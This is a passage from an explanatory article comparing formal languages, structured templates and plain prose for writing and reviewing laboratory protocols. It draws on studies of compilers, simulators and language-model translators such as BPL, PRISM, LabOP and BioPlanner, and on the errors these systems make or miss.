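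They also wrote programs for five real incidents, including a laboratory explosion and a case in which someone mixed two swimming-pool cleaners and produced a toxic gas. The type system flagged all five. It accepted 14 assays known to be safe, and solving the type constraints took about 1.6 seconds on average. The incidents mainly test the table. The safe assays give only a little information about false alarms, because even with none in 14 assays, the true rate could be as high as 19% (at the 95% confidence level).

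Some experiments require a hazardous reaction, so users can override the warnings and run the program. The compiler finds the hazard and a person decides whether to accept it, as this view recommends.

BioScript also shows how this view can conflict with the wish for explicit steps. Across seven assays, its programs had 65% fewer lines than the BioCoder versions, partly because the compiler infers transfers and movements that the author leaves out. This is convenient for the author and does not weaken the automatic checks, but a reader will not see every transfer written out.

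*Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the paper, contrasts these guarantees with Puddle, a droplet platform that relies on feedback while an experiment is running. Feedback can deal with events that nobody could predict from the code, such as a droplet getting stuck, but by then the reagents are already in use. The commentary also argues that the guarantees should carry over when someone adapts a program for a new purpose. With a compiler this is easy to test, since anyone can rerun the checks on the altered program, whereas a colleague's approval of the old version does not carry over as easily.

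### The Biology Protocol Language and automatic repair

The Biology Protocol Language (BPL), introduced in *Towards autonomous biology*, applies a type system to ordinary laboratory protocols. Every quantity has a physical unit, every reagent has a declared physical form, and the compiler tracks the state of every container. The protocol's writer has to state assumptions that prose would leave implicit, and the compiler rejects physically impossible operations. For example, a rule about physical forms could stop an instruction to pipette a dry powder.

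Few biologists would want to write BPL by hand, so it comes with a translation system called BPL-COGEN. A language model with 30 billion parameters, trained further for this task, turns a written procedure into BPL. The compiler repeatedly lists any errors for the model to fix until the program satisfies all the constraints. On 300 published papers from *Nature Protocols*, the system scored 95.1 for overall fidelity. The developers also used single BPL programs for both manual work and a liquid-handling robot, including to build a set of DNA constructs for making a fluorescent protein.

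The fidelity score measures how closely the translation matches the published protocol, not how many errors the compiler finds. A translation that copied a wrong wavelength from the source would still count as faithful. The abstract gives only the overall figure, 95.1, which could reflect many trivial differences or a few badly damaged protocols.

Reviewers should pay particular attention to the repair loop, because an inconsistency shows that at least one number is wrong but not which one. Suppose a compiler reports that the dye protocol is 4 mL short. A model could fix this by preparing more dye, which is correct. It could also cut the number of wells from 96 to 80, or reduce the dye in each well from 250 to 208 µL. All three changes satisfy the material balance if no dye stays behind in the trough, but the last one lowers the ratio of dye to sample from 50:1 to about 42:1 and so changes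 the assay.

The missing unit is potentially worse. The compiler reports that "10" is not a duration, and the model adds "minutes". That happens to be right, but "seconds" and "hours" would also pass the units check. A reader could have noticed the gap in the original sentence, but the repaired version no longer shows it.

*BioProAgent* reports a case in which its rule engine rejected a centrifuge step at 25,000 g and the model reduced the speed to 15,000 g. The lower speed is safe for the centrifuge, but it may leave material suspended that the faster spin would have collected. Someone needs to decide whether to spin for longer, use another centrifuge or accept the difference.

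Checking is still worthwhile. When people write protocols themselves, whoever gets the error message knows what the experiment is for and can choose the right repair, but in an automatic loop the message goes to a model that may have to guess. A reviewer should therefore receive a list of the repairs along with the clean protocol. Models can also flag their guesses. In one of Hsu and colleagues' tests, the plan called for storing a sealed plate at 4 °C indefinitely, which the robots' documentation did not cover. GPT-5 entered 24 hours and added a note for the researcher to adjust it.

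Clarifying the scope of an experiment with the user before drafting also seems to help. *BioProAgent* includes a tool for this. When its developers removed the tool, the drafts' average score for scientific quality, assigned by a language model, fell from 0.591 to 0.403.

### PRISM and BioProAgent

PRISM puts a simulation between the language model and the robots. Hsu and colleagues built a virtual copy of a laboratory containing a pipetting robot, a robotic arm, machines that seal and unseal plates, a thermocycler (which repeatedly heats and cools samples) and a plate reader. When something goes wrong there, the model receives an English description of the problem and tries again.

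Six language models from 2025 had to turn the same plan for PCR, a routine method of copying DNA, into robot commands. GPT-5 got it right the first time. The other five left out the commands to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before putting a plate in, which could have damaged real equipment. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had corrected their protocols by the second simulation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by the third. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and a simulation may find little to correct when the best of them write so short a workflow.

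The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also passed its third simulation, but its protocol had the reader measure the plate with the seal still on. The simulation found no fault because the robots could carry out every step. A researcher had to catch the omission, which was of the same kind as the missing blank. Once told about the missing step, the model added the command to peel off the seal.

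A model's review of its own work was no substitute for simulation. Hsu and colleagues turned the simulation off and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would put two plates in the reader at once. In its first review, the model detected the conflict and moved one plate. In its second, it detected that this plate now blocked another position and moved it again. It then classed the protocol as ready, although the robot would still have pushed plates into closed machines and held some of them the wrong way round.

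A researcher reads every final protocol to confirm that it has the right operations, order and parameters, because PRISM does not simulate liquids, reactions or biology, and the model may have changed the science while correcting the movements. The finished PCR protocol ran on the real robots without anyone stepping in, and its readings were consistent with those a scientist obtained by hand.

*BioProAgent* has no comparable laboratory run, but its simulated tests show the value of passing a check more clearly. A fixed controller outside the language model decides what happens next. If the rule engine finds a command that exceeds an instrument's limits, the controller blocks it and has the model rewrite the code. The table compares BioProAgent with other ways of using language models. ReAct and AutoGPT are general designs for AI agents, and both used Gemini 3 Flash, the same model as BioProAgent.

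| Method | Compliance with instrument limits | Parameter accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 99.5% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly | 99.6% | 28.7% |
| ReAct | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| AutoGPT | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 61.0% |

The paper's abstract highlights the gap between BioProAgent's 95.6% compliance and ReAct's 21.0%, but directly prompted models complied with the limits more often than either. They wrote simple, cautious code that rarely exceeded a limit but got most of the parameters wrong. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that a protocol is right. BioProAgent's more impressive result is that it got 61.0% of the parameters right, although somebody would still have to correct about two in five.

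ReAct had access to the same rule engine but often did not use it, which is a good argument for making checks compulsory. But compulsory checks were not enough on their own. In a test with planted violations, a version of ReAct that could not stop until its code passed got stuck in a loop every time, while BioProAgent corrected 90% of the cases. BioProAgent also depended far more on its controller than on its checks. Removing verification lowered compliance from 95.6% to 90.2%, while removing the controller lowered it to 4.9%.

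To catch scientific errors, BioProAgent has a language model review each draft against criteria that include standard controls. AutoLabs, a system for automated chemistry, does the same with a checklist that covers units, timing and transfers between plates. Such a reviewer might well notice the missing blank without a special rule for Bradford assays, but it can also make a protocol worse. According to R&D World, AutoLabs was better at catching errors in chemical amounts without the checklist, but could then add needless steps, such as adding water again. Unlike a compiler, which applies the same rules every time, a language model may also flag an error in one reading and miss it in the next.

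### What people still checked at Ginkgo and Google

In OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein without living cells. OpenAI describes strict automatic validation, but at least one impossible instruction reached the laboratory staff. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that when the team offered the model new reagents, it tried to include as many as possible and set the amount of water to a negative number.

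A recipe can easily produce a negative water volume when water fills whatever space is left. In a hypothetical 20 µL reaction with 22 µL of other ingredients, the water comes out at −2 µL. A one-line range check would catch this. The article does not explain why the validation had not caught the error, or say whether the validation was already in use.

Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. In the made-up example, they would have used 22 µL, leaving every ingredient about 9% more dilute than the model specified. A strict software check would have rejected the design or sent it back to the model. But people could not have thought this carefully about each of tens of thousands of mixtures.

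*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a more thorough check. Its system, VERID, keeps a virtual copy of a robotic workstation and updates it as work proceeds. An AI agent can test a block of commands on the copy any number of times, but the block must pass before it can run on the real robot. Because the simulation starts from the current state of the equipment, it can reject a command that was fine an hour earlier but would now draw from an empty well. It also checks tip supplies, lids, overflows, collisions and dangerous chemical combinations. The published tests used only food colouring and water, so they don't show whether the chemical rules work.

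In one test, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. A person reading the protocol would almost certainly have missed a difference of 0.8 mm. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips, leaving the eighth dry, and the new plan passed.

The repair then distorted the measurements. Mixing coated the inside of the seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and added about 41% to the intended dose. Readings from the eighth tip looked too low, although it was the only one delivering the right amount. The agent discovered this when it repeated the experiment with a different tip left dry and the low readings moved to that tip. The simulator correctly applied its rules for shape and volume, but it had no rule for liquid clinging to plastic.

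In another test, the agent prepared a series of dilutions in which each step should have halved the concentration. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. Over eleven steps at 1.5, the final dilution would be about 86-fold instead of 2,048-fold. The agent suspected poor mixing, but a human operator had to watch video from the side of the plate to find the causes. The tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, and some pressed against the floor and became partly blocked. Raising them by 1.5 mm and mixing over the full depth of liquid brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

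Much of the human review that Delley and colleagues describe is of this kind. People examine a run afterwards, using synchronised video, code and a record of each well, and their corrections go into an archive for training. They also remain in charge of the overall scientific direction.

Google is using its agents for more than coloured water. *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, which Google Research published on 16 October 2026, announces designed proteins that bind cancer targets. In this kind of work, a plan can lack something scientific, such as a control. 张 reports that in a screen involving myoglobin, a muscle protein, the system at one point appeared to have found a better molecule, but added controls showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. A check on volumes, lids or collisions would not have stopped the earlier plan, which lacked those controls.

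## The case for reviewing protocols in plain language

Scientists already know how to review a protocol written in ordinary sentences. They do it in laboratory meetings, in comments on a colleague's draft and at the bench. On this view, people should go on reading sentences, and software should produce any code a robot needs.

The paper *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* states that people "effortlessly comprehend" protocols in natural language. One of its examples is an instruction to split a mixture equally between two 50 mL flasks, which a chemist can follow without further explanation. The instruction also stays correct if an earlier step changes the amount of mixture, whereas a command to move 15 mL into each flask would not.

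Prose can also explain why a step is there. Suppose the dye protocol contained this line:

> Read the absorbance at 450 nm, where dye that has bound protein absorbs the most light.

A reviewer who knows the assay would see that the reason and the number conflict, and one who doesn't could look up the peak in the manufacturer's instructions. Either of them would have much less to question in a field containing only `450:nanometer`. A sentence about subtracting the background would also prompt a reader to ask which well is used to measure it.

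An explanation helps only if it gives the real reason for the choice. A language model that picked 450 nm by mistake could still add the true statement that many plate assays use this wavelength. Formal languages can also record reasons, as in EXACT's goal field, but an author has to fill it in.

Reviewers can miss defects when a protocol is easy to read. Experts get through vague instructions quickly because they fill the gaps from experience. For example, a reviewer might read "Incubate for 10" as ten minutes without noticing that the unit is missing.

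The argument against low-level formats is stronger. If a format lists every well separately, the two sentences about pipetting the samples and adding the dye become 192 transfers. All 192 could be correct while the wavelength, on a single line after them, is wrong. *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (Bartley, Beal and colleagues, 2023) argues that this level of detail "often obscures understanding" and ties a protocol too closely to one laboratory.

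There are two ways to let reviewers keep reading plain language. The protocol can be written in a formal language, from which software generates readable text or a diagram, or it can stay in prose and an AI model can check it directly.

### How LabOP works

BioCoder was an early system for rendering formal protocols in English. The Laboratory Open Protocol language (LabOP) goes further by producing several kinds of output from one formal source. Bartley and colleagues developed it after a US defence research programme of more than 100 researchers, in which biologists and automation specialists at over 20 organisations had to share protocols.

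Their main example is a plate-reader calibration from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition for students. It uses LUDOX, a suspension of silica particles in water. The experimenter adds water to four wells of a 96-well plate, adds LUDOX to four others, and measures the absorbance of all eight, originally at 600 nm. This gives a baseline for the cloudiness readings that biologists use to estimate how many cells a culture contains.

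Bartley and colleagues drew up seven requirements in discussions with industrial and academic laboratories. The table shows how LabOP handles each of them for the LUDOX protocol.

| Requirement | In the LUDOX example |
|---|---|
| People or machines can run the protocol | LabOP produces instructions for pipetting by hand and code for robots |
| It can move between laboratories | "96-well plate" stays general until a laboratory matches it to its own stock |
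| It can describe varied workflows | Water and LUDOX can go in in either order, and an optional branch repeats a reading that is out of tolerance |
| It keeps records of each run | A record stores the time of each step and the data that passed between steps |
| It tracks versions | Ordinary version-control software compares two versions line by line |
| Software can check completeness and coherence | A validator reports parts that the author has not connected |
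| Laboratories can plan time and equipment | Limits on timing let software draw up a schedule |

LabOP separates information into three layers. Operation libraries define general actions, such as measuring absorbance, and what each one needs. A protocol connects these actions into a particular workflow. An execution record describes one run of that workflow, including who or what carried it out.

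Most of LabOP's actions come from Autoprotocol, but Bartley and colleagues replaced some with broader ones. For example, Autoprotocol describes mixing with a pipette as a series of repeated liquid movements, which is more detail than a person at the bench needs. LabOP can also apply an action to a group of wells without listing each one.

The workflow is a graph in which arrows connect the activities. Software works through it by passing markers called tokens along the arrows. An activity can start once all its inputs have tokens. It then uses up those tokens and sends out new ones. For LUDOX, this happens roughly as follows:

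1. A starting token triggers the activity that obtains an empty plate.
2. That activity sends out a token representing the plate, which goes to the activities that select wells.
3. The steps that add water and LUDOX are now both ready. They can run in either order, or together.
4. Once the wells are full, the measurement can start. It also needs a token carrying the wavelength, and it produces the absorbance readings.

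A numbered list for the bench has to put either water or LUDOX first, so a reader may wonder whether the order matters, but the graph shows that it doesn't.

### What LabOP's validation establishes

LabOP uses the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a standard for describing the pattern that linked data should follow, to check whether a protocol is a complete and consistent data structure. In Bartley and colleagues' example, the check flags a protocol whose start, end and parameters do not connect into a coherent workflow.

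A pass is useful, but it shows only that the parts fit together. If an author selected water for all eight wells, the LUDOX graph could still have a valid shape, though the calibration would be useless. The check also doesn't establish that the liquid fits in the wells. Bartley and colleagues suggest using simulation for that.

Encoding the dye protocol in LabOP would probably expose the missing unit, because LabOP stores measurements with units from a standard vocabulary. Finding the dye shortage would take a simulation that tracked volumes, and neither step would catch the wrong wavelength or the missing blank.

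### The LUDOX protocol in five forms

An author can write a LabOP protocol as a Python script. The LUDOX script links water to its entry in the chemical database PubChem, declares the wavelength as an input, selects the wells and calls the measurement. Bartley and colleagues accept that many experimentalists cannot program at this level. They expect programmers to build visual editors for these users, and offer one called LabOPed.

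LabOP can also draw the protocol as a graph, with blue arrows for the order of steps and black arrows for the flow of materials and data. The LUDOX graph has 11 elements: seven activities from the libraries, the start, a fork, the wavelength input and the absorbance output. This is a large graph for an experiment that can be described in one sentence, and the dye protocol would need a considerably larger one.

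Markdown, a simple text format with headings, lists and links, is the form closest to ordinary prose. Each step becomes a readable instruction. Unlike most ordinary prose, the Markdown version links the names of the two materials to their PubChem entries, which give purity and supplier information, so a reviewer can check exactly which substance the author meant.

For an automated laboratory, LabOP can produce Autoprotocol instructions, in which a group of wells called `samples` receives the liquids and then goes to the plate reader. Autoprotocol has no branches, so a protocol that sometimes repeats a reading may become several files, and someone has to choose which to run next. The Opentrons version is code for a pipetting robot and must name the exact type of plate.

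The same engine produces all these outputs. It simulates the protocol and translates each activity in turn. The reviewer can read the protocol in Markdown while the robot receives it as code, so nobody has to write it twice.

### What a rendering can hide

Instructions for a technician and for a robot can differ in ways that matter, even when they come from the same source. A technician told to use a 96-well plate will pick up a suitable one, but instructions for an Opentrons robot must specify the brand because plates vary in shape. LabOP searches the laboratory's stock for plates that fit the description, and the version Bartley and colleagues published then selects one arbitrarily.

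If the source for the dye assay specified only a 96-well plate, LabOP could select one whose wells are too small. The plate would then overflow even though the rendering was accurate. A laboratory can prevent this by writing a stricter description or replacing the selection rule with its own.

Some parameters may also change after the review. *LabOP*, Bioprotocols' introductory page for the software, shows a user supplying the wavelength, 600 nm, when generating the Markdown text. Somebody could later run the same protocol with a different wavelength, which the reviewer would never have seen, even though the approved text was correct for the first run.

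The Markdown and the robot code also come from separate translators, so an error can affect one and not the other. In 2022, a user reported possibly incorrect output from the Markdown export, according to the project history in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenCollective*. A contributor later submitted a change to make the export handle coordinates more robustly. If the Markdown showed the wrong wells, a reviewer could waste time on an error the robot would not make, or approve a layout the robot would not follow.

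Corrections are awkward too. Other formats cannot express everything that LabOP can, so software cannot generally convert files exported from LabOP back into it. If a reviewer changes 450 to 595 in the Markdown copy, somebody still has to change the LabOP source. One contributor proposed an editor that would carry changes in both directions, with links to Microsoft Word and language models.

Prose generated from a structured protocol may lack the author's reasoning, which is part of what makes prose attractive. Software can turn a wavelength field into a sentence, but it cannot add the author's reason for choosing that wavelength unless the source contains it.

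Careful record-keeping would reduce most of these risks. LabOP puts a version tag in its Markdown, so a technician can tell whether a printed copy is out of date. A laboratory could also generate the reviewer's text and the robot's code together, from the same version and inputs. It could then list beside the text every choice that only the code contains. For the dye protocol, that list would include the plate model and its well volume.

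### LabOP's adoption by 2026

LabOP is free, and people outside the original team have worked on it. The project's commit history on Ecosyste.ms shows that contributors encoded protocols from an interlaboratory study. *Advancing Reproducible Science through Open Source Laboratory Protocols as Software* (Luiza, 2023) describes a student project to use LabOP to convert ordinary protocols for Hamilton's pipetting robots.

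There is little public sign of wide use, however. Bioprotocols' *Releases* lists only two releases of the software. In July 2023, one of LabOP's developers reported that it was missing from PyPI, the usual source of Python packages and the one given in the installation instructions. Bioprotocols' *Issues* still listed the problem as open in May 2024.

In May 2026, the community's landing page still gave October 2022 as the date of its last major workshops. In March 2026, the Bioprotocols Working Group listed no leadership term later than the one that ended in October 2025, and one of the three seats on its finance committee was vacant. The group also had little money. Fallon (2024), its chair, told colleagues that he had donated a small amount ($14, according to the attached receipt) in the hope of covering costs such as domain registration.

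These records cannot rule out private use of LabOP, which might leave no public trace. Hundreds of laboratories have run the LUDOX calibration, but that is not evidence that they adopted LabOP, since iGEM introduced the calibration in 2016 and anyone can follow it without LabOP.

Reviewers who read a rendering of a structured protocol depend on software that someone has to maintain. When a robot's manufacturer changes its code library, the translation software has to change too. A prose protocol from 2016 is still readable today without this work.

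### Keeping the protocol in prose

Formally encoding a protocol also takes skilled labour at the start. *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* describes extensive collaboration between scientists who know the experiment and specialists who turn that knowledge into software. A company may recover the cost of this work if it will run an assay thousands of times, but a laboratory that will run it twice probably won't.

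The alternative is to leave the protocol in prose and have an AI model check it for errors before a person reads it. Like BioProAgent's reviewer, the model would not need a separate rule for each assay. It could also flag a "10" that has no unit, and the author could add the unit, such as minutes, to the same sentence. If a technician then does the work by hand, the protocol does not have to be turned into robot code, which could introduce errors.

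Such a checker may still need some structure internally. *BioPRM* (2026) describes one that checks protocols step by step. Its source protocols include prose from protocols.io, a site where scientists share methods. But before the test, a language model helps arrange them into ordered actions, objects and parameters, so the results don't show directly how well the checker would handle raw prose.

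*BioPRM* also limits what counts as an error. Leaving out an optional detail is not an error by itself, and neither is leaving out a prerequisite outside the part of the procedure under review. These limits are a sensible way to avoid pointless warnings, but anyone using a checker with such rules should know about them, because a protocol that gets no warnings could still be incomplete.

### The unreviewed step between prose and robot

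If a robot will do the experiment, a person or program has to translate the approved prose into commands. This happens after the review and may involve decisions that the reviewer never sees. For example, "Add 250 µL of dye to every well and shake for 30 seconds" doesn't specify the shaking speed, the order of the wells or whether to change tips between them.

*Airalogy* (2025) shows how few steps can separate a plain-language description from a robot's actions. In its proof of concept, a user describes a pipetting task in ordinary language, a language model translates the description into commands for the OT-2 robot, and the software sends them to the machine. This is very convenient, but someone who reviewed only the user's description would not have reviewed the commands.

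A translator often has to add things for a protocol to work. In *BioMARS* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Qiu and colleagues' cell-culture system, the software inserted a step that the original protocol had left implicit, adding liquid before resuspending material. The addition makes sense because material can't be resuspended without liquid, but a reviewer would also want to know which liquid and how much.

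Translators also leave out steps. *ProtoAct* (2026) reports a test on a protocol for cells from the lining of blood vessels. The language model Qwen3-Max, with an automatic checker, restored an unstated transfer before the centrifuge step but missed the removal of the washing solution. It included the full washing procedure when it also had annotated examples. A biologist reading the prose could have found nothing wrong and approved an experiment that the robot would carry out incorrectly.

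One response is to check the translation with a different model. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes a system in which one model structures the protocol and another compares the resulting commands with the prose. If the instrument counts in seconds, for instance, "2 hours" should become 7,200. The second model is meant to avoid the bias of a model checking its own work.

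Using a second model to check the converted commands against the prose should catch many conversion errors. The check is less reliable where the prose is ambiguous, because both models may make the same guess. If both read "Incubate for 10" as ten minutes, the commands will match that interpretation and the second model may flag no error. Their agreement would be useful evidence about the translation, but not about what the author meant.

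*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends that a protocol compiler output the values it chose, the alternatives it rejected, any errors, and the conditions that must hold before each step, so that people can inspect them. For the ambiguous incubation, the reviewer could then see "10 minutes" with "10 seconds" listed as a rejected reading. This keeps most of the review in ordinary language and draws attention to the few places where the compiler had to choose.

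Even with a perfect translation, a reviewer may not know what will happen if an AI agent controls the equipment. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a specification for connecting agents to laboratory instruments and describes agents that can update parameters in real time. The reviewer might then do better to approve limits than single values. In the dye assay, an agent could choose any incubation time between 5 and 45 minutes but have to ask before changing the wavelength.

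### Fixed headings with coded fields: ICH M11

Clinical trials offer a middle course between prose and a formal language. A clinical trial protocol explains the trial's purpose, design and procedures, and is much longer than a laboratory assay protocol. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry, has developed a common template, M11, for these protocols.

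ICH adopted the final version of M11 on 19 November 2025 (*Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol [CeSHarP]*, 2025), just over three years after it released a draft for consultation. The US Food and Drug Administration published its version in May 2026 as a nonbinding recommendation.

It has three parts: a guideline that sets out the principles, a template that provides the headings and instructions for content, and a technical specification that defines the data fields computers use to exchange the protocol. People can therefore read paragraphs of explanation under familiar headings while software reads particular items from coded fields. The top-level headings stay the same across trials, but authors can add, remove or change many of the lower-level sections.

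One stated aim of FDA's *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026) is to help reviewers. According to the document, differences in format and core content make protocols harder to search, review and assess. The template puts the same information in the same place each time, with the details that trial staff need most near the front. It also removes unnecessary repetition where possible, which should prevent some inconsistencies, such as two different figures for the same dose.

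The guidance makes only limited claims about what this achieves. It does not explain how to design a good trial or define a well-crafted protocol, and a protocol could have every heading in the right place and still describe a poor experiment.

The effort and benefits would also be different in an ordinary laboratory. The technical specification alone runs to 302 pages (ICH, 2025). Regulators and ethics committees gain a lot from a shared layout because they read protocols from many sponsors. A supervisor who reads three assay protocols a month, all from the same group, would gain less and could manage with a one-page template.

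For plate assays, such a template might have free text for the purpose and the reason for each main choice, coded fields for volumes, times and wavelengths, and a heading for controls. Software could check the volumes. The reviewer would read the reason for the wavelength beside its value, and would see under "Controls" whether the protocol lists a blank well.

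## Whether conversion to a structured format preserves the protocol

Most protocols start as prose, so a person or program has to convert them before anyone can review them in a structured format. If the conversion changes the protocol, the reviewer may approve an experiment that differs from the one in the original.

Human review of explicit steps and software checks both depend on a correct conversion before the review begins. A compiler, for example, can only check the program it is given. Reviewing the prose instead only postpones the problem if a robot will do the work, because the prose must still be converted into instructions for the robot.

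### Three conversion faults

A conversion can lose a detail, invent one to fill a required field, or change how the steps relate to one another. *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* includes an example with all three faults, a recipe for pasta Bolognese that its translation system turned into code. In the recipe, the garlic cooks on medium to high heat without stirring. The code omits the instruction not to stir and sets the heat to 325 °F, a figure that is not in the recipe. It also changes a simmer of 5 to 10 minutes to exactly 7.5 minutes. In the recipe, the onions fry in the pan with the oil, but the code puts them in a separate container and never adds them to the sauce.

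These faults are hard to notice for someone who reads only the code. Nothing there shows that a warning is missing, and 325 °F looks like any other setting. The problem with the onions is even harder to notice because the line that fries them is fine by itself. The reader would have to check the rest of the recipe to see that no later step uses them.

The same things can happen to one sentence of the dye protocol:

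> Add 250 µL of dye to every well and shake for 30 seconds.

A faithful conversion into pseudocode might be:

```
add(reagent="dye", volume="250 µL", wells="all")
shake(item="plate", duration="30 seconds", speed="not stated")
```

This one is unfaithful:

```
for well in sample_wells:
    add(reagent="dye", volume="250 µL", well=well)
    shake(item="plate", duration="30 seconds", speed="600 rpm")
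```

The structured version adds dye only to the sample wells instead of to "every well", so the standards get none and there is no standard curve. It also specifies a shaking speed of 600 revolutions per minute, which is not in the original. The shaking is now inside the loop, so it happens after each of the 72 sample wells instead of once at the end, for a total of 36 minutes. By the end of the ten-minute incubation, the first sample would have been in the dye for about 46 minutes and the last for little more than 10.

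Both versions have valid syntax, named arguments and a unit for every quantity. The unfaithful version looks more complete because it includes a shaking speed.

### How BioPlanner turned prose into pseudocode

*BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of pseudocode for laboratory protocols, aimed to score language models automatically on how well they plan experiments. Prose is hard to score because a tiny change can ruin an experiment, and because one correct protocol may describe a technique in one line while another takes several paragraphs. If a model has to choose its steps from a list of functions, scoring becomes more like marking a multiple-choice test.

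In one study, GPT-4 converted 100 protocols from protocols.io into pseudocode. For each protocol, it first defined a set of "pseudofunctions", such as `add_ethanol` and `dry_pellet`, and then rewrote the steps using only those functions. The average protocol had 12.5 steps and became 17.2 lines of pseudocode, with about ten different functions.

Automatic checks returned the code to GPT-4 if it was not valid Python, defined no functions, had a function without arguments, or gave a number without a unit. GPT-4 could also get an error message with instructions to remove comments from its functions and make the function names clearer instead. This probably made the code more uniform, but a warning or the reason for a step would naturally go in a comment. GPT-4 then checked its own output for errors and omissions.

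The checks on syntax, arguments and units don't compare the code with the original prose, so they would accept the unfaithful version of the dye step.

### What the laboratory scientist corrected

A laboratory scientist then went through the originals and the pseudocode line by line, correcting the pseudocode where necessary.

| Corrections to the pseudocode | Protocols |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| One to three lines | 24 |
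| More than three lines | 17 |

The 41 protocols that needed corrections had an average of 11.8 edited lines each, or about 484 in total. The 24 with light edits account for at most 72 of those lines, so the other 17 must have averaged at least 24, which is more lines than a typical protocol in the set contains. These 17 were either unusually long or needed something close to a rewrite. Most conversions were clean, and the errors were concentrated in a few that were quite bad.

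The most common fault was a missing unit, even though the automatic checks tested for this. O'Donoghue and colleagues thought that most of these omissions would not stop a competent scientist. Missing details of technique were more serious, and were usually lost from long steps that explained in detail how to handle a sample. The pseudocode also sometimes named a material, such as a buffer, without listing its ingredients.

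The protocols were probably easier to convert than those used in many laboratories, because O'Donoghue and colleagues excluded any that contained images or tables or were written too poorly for a person to reproduce the experiment.

One of their examples is ethanol precipitation, a routine way to concentrate DNA. The table compares part of the original with the pseudocode.

| Original | Pseudocode |
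|---|---|
| Add sodium acetate or ammonium acetate | Add sodium acetate |
| Add 2–3 volumes of 100% ethanol | Add 2 volumes of ethanol |
| Add the desired quantity of water, vortex and spin down | Resuspend in the desired volume of TE buffer |

The choice of TE, a buffer that keeps the pH neutral, is defensible because a note in the original recommends it over water. But someone reading only the pseudocode would not know that the instruction itself was to use water, or that it included mixing and spinning. The code also dries `pellet` but then resuspends `pellet_a`, which no earlier step has produced. A person would understand this at once, but strict software would report an error.

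O'Donoghue and colleagues used this version as the correct answer when scoring models. The scientist who checked it either missed these differences or considered them harmless.

They also had GPT-4 write a new protocol, for growing a harmless laboratory bacterium and freezing it for storage, using functions from the existing protocols. A biologist followed the pseudocode, and the bacteria grew again after thawing. In the line that adds the growth medium, the volume is given as 5, and the unit, millilitres, appears only in a comment. Another line adds "glycerol", with a comment giving the concentration as 50%. The comments therefore supplied a unit and the composition of a material, two kinds of detail the scientist had found missing from other conversions.

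### What BioPlanner measured

The main experiments used the corrected pseudocode to test models. In one task, the model saw part of a protocol and chose the next function from a shuffled list. GPT-4 chose correctly 57.0% of the time and GPT-3.5 36.1%. A biomedical sciences undergraduate with internet access got 54.8% on 32 questions. Both models are several generations old, so these scores are now of historical interest.

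GPT-4 also did only slightly better than chance at picking out the reference pseudocode when shown it alongside a version written by a model. It may have missed errors, or the model's version may often have been just as good.

In BioPlanner, the scientist had both the prose and pseudocode versions and looked for differences between them. The study did not test whether people review protocols better in pseudocode. It included no review of the same protocols in prose alone, and no defects were planted to see which format exposed more of them.

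### Agreement with expert translators

The system in *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* works in three stages. The first puts actions and parameters into fields. The second tracks which materials each step produces and uses up, and fills in missing information. The third runs through the steps to find limits that depend on more than one step. For example, if one step adds 35 mL of water to a flask and the next adds 25 mL, the flask must hold more than 60 mL.

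The test set contained 75 experiments with 1,166 steps, from fields including genetics, chemical synthesis and ecology. Thirty-five experienced scientists, seven for each of five fields, translated the protocols by hand and settled their differences in workshops. The system's translations averaged more than 85% similarity to the experts' versions on every measure, well above the strongest alternative.

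The measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count matching words and phrases. On whole sentences, "pour cold water" would score as a close match for "pour hot water", so the researchers compared the translations field by field. This is an improvement, but, as with BPL-COGEN's fidelity score, an average doesn't show which field is wrong. If the dye protocol had 30 fields and a conversion got one wrong, it would score about 97% whether the error was in the wavelength or the name of the plate.

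The experts' versions were also not pure translations, because the experts were told to estimate reasonable values for missing quantities. A system could therefore score well by filling gaps as an expert would. A robot needs those values, but a reviewer also needs to know that they were missing from the original.

In one example, the system received a protocol for purifying a protein from cells, with several values removed. It restored centrifuge speeds, a salt concentration and a temperature, all matching the published protocol. One speed was 55,000 revolutions per minute, which would be hard to work out from the surrounding sentences. The system draws on a collection of existing protocols, so it might do much worse with a new method, though it would still produce a number.

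The human experts were sometimes more cautious. When one step omitted the name of a buffer, the experts answered "NONE", while the system correctly supplied the name. In another step, the experts filled the gap with "water" and the system with "RNase-free water", which was better because ordinary water may contain enzymes that destroy the RNA being purified. Banning inferred values would therefore discard some good answers, so it seems better to keep them and label them as inferred.

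The system also made errors with long sentences. It kept only the temperature from an instruction to incubate cells overnight at 37 °C with 5% carbon dioxide. Another instruction was to wash cells twice with PBS, a salt solution, and then add a medium that makes them develop into bone cells. The system merged these actions into a single step of washing the cells with the bone-cell medium.

It ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would be much less likely to merge those actions. However, the 2026 ProtoAct test showed that omissions still occur.

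### Fixed lists of actions

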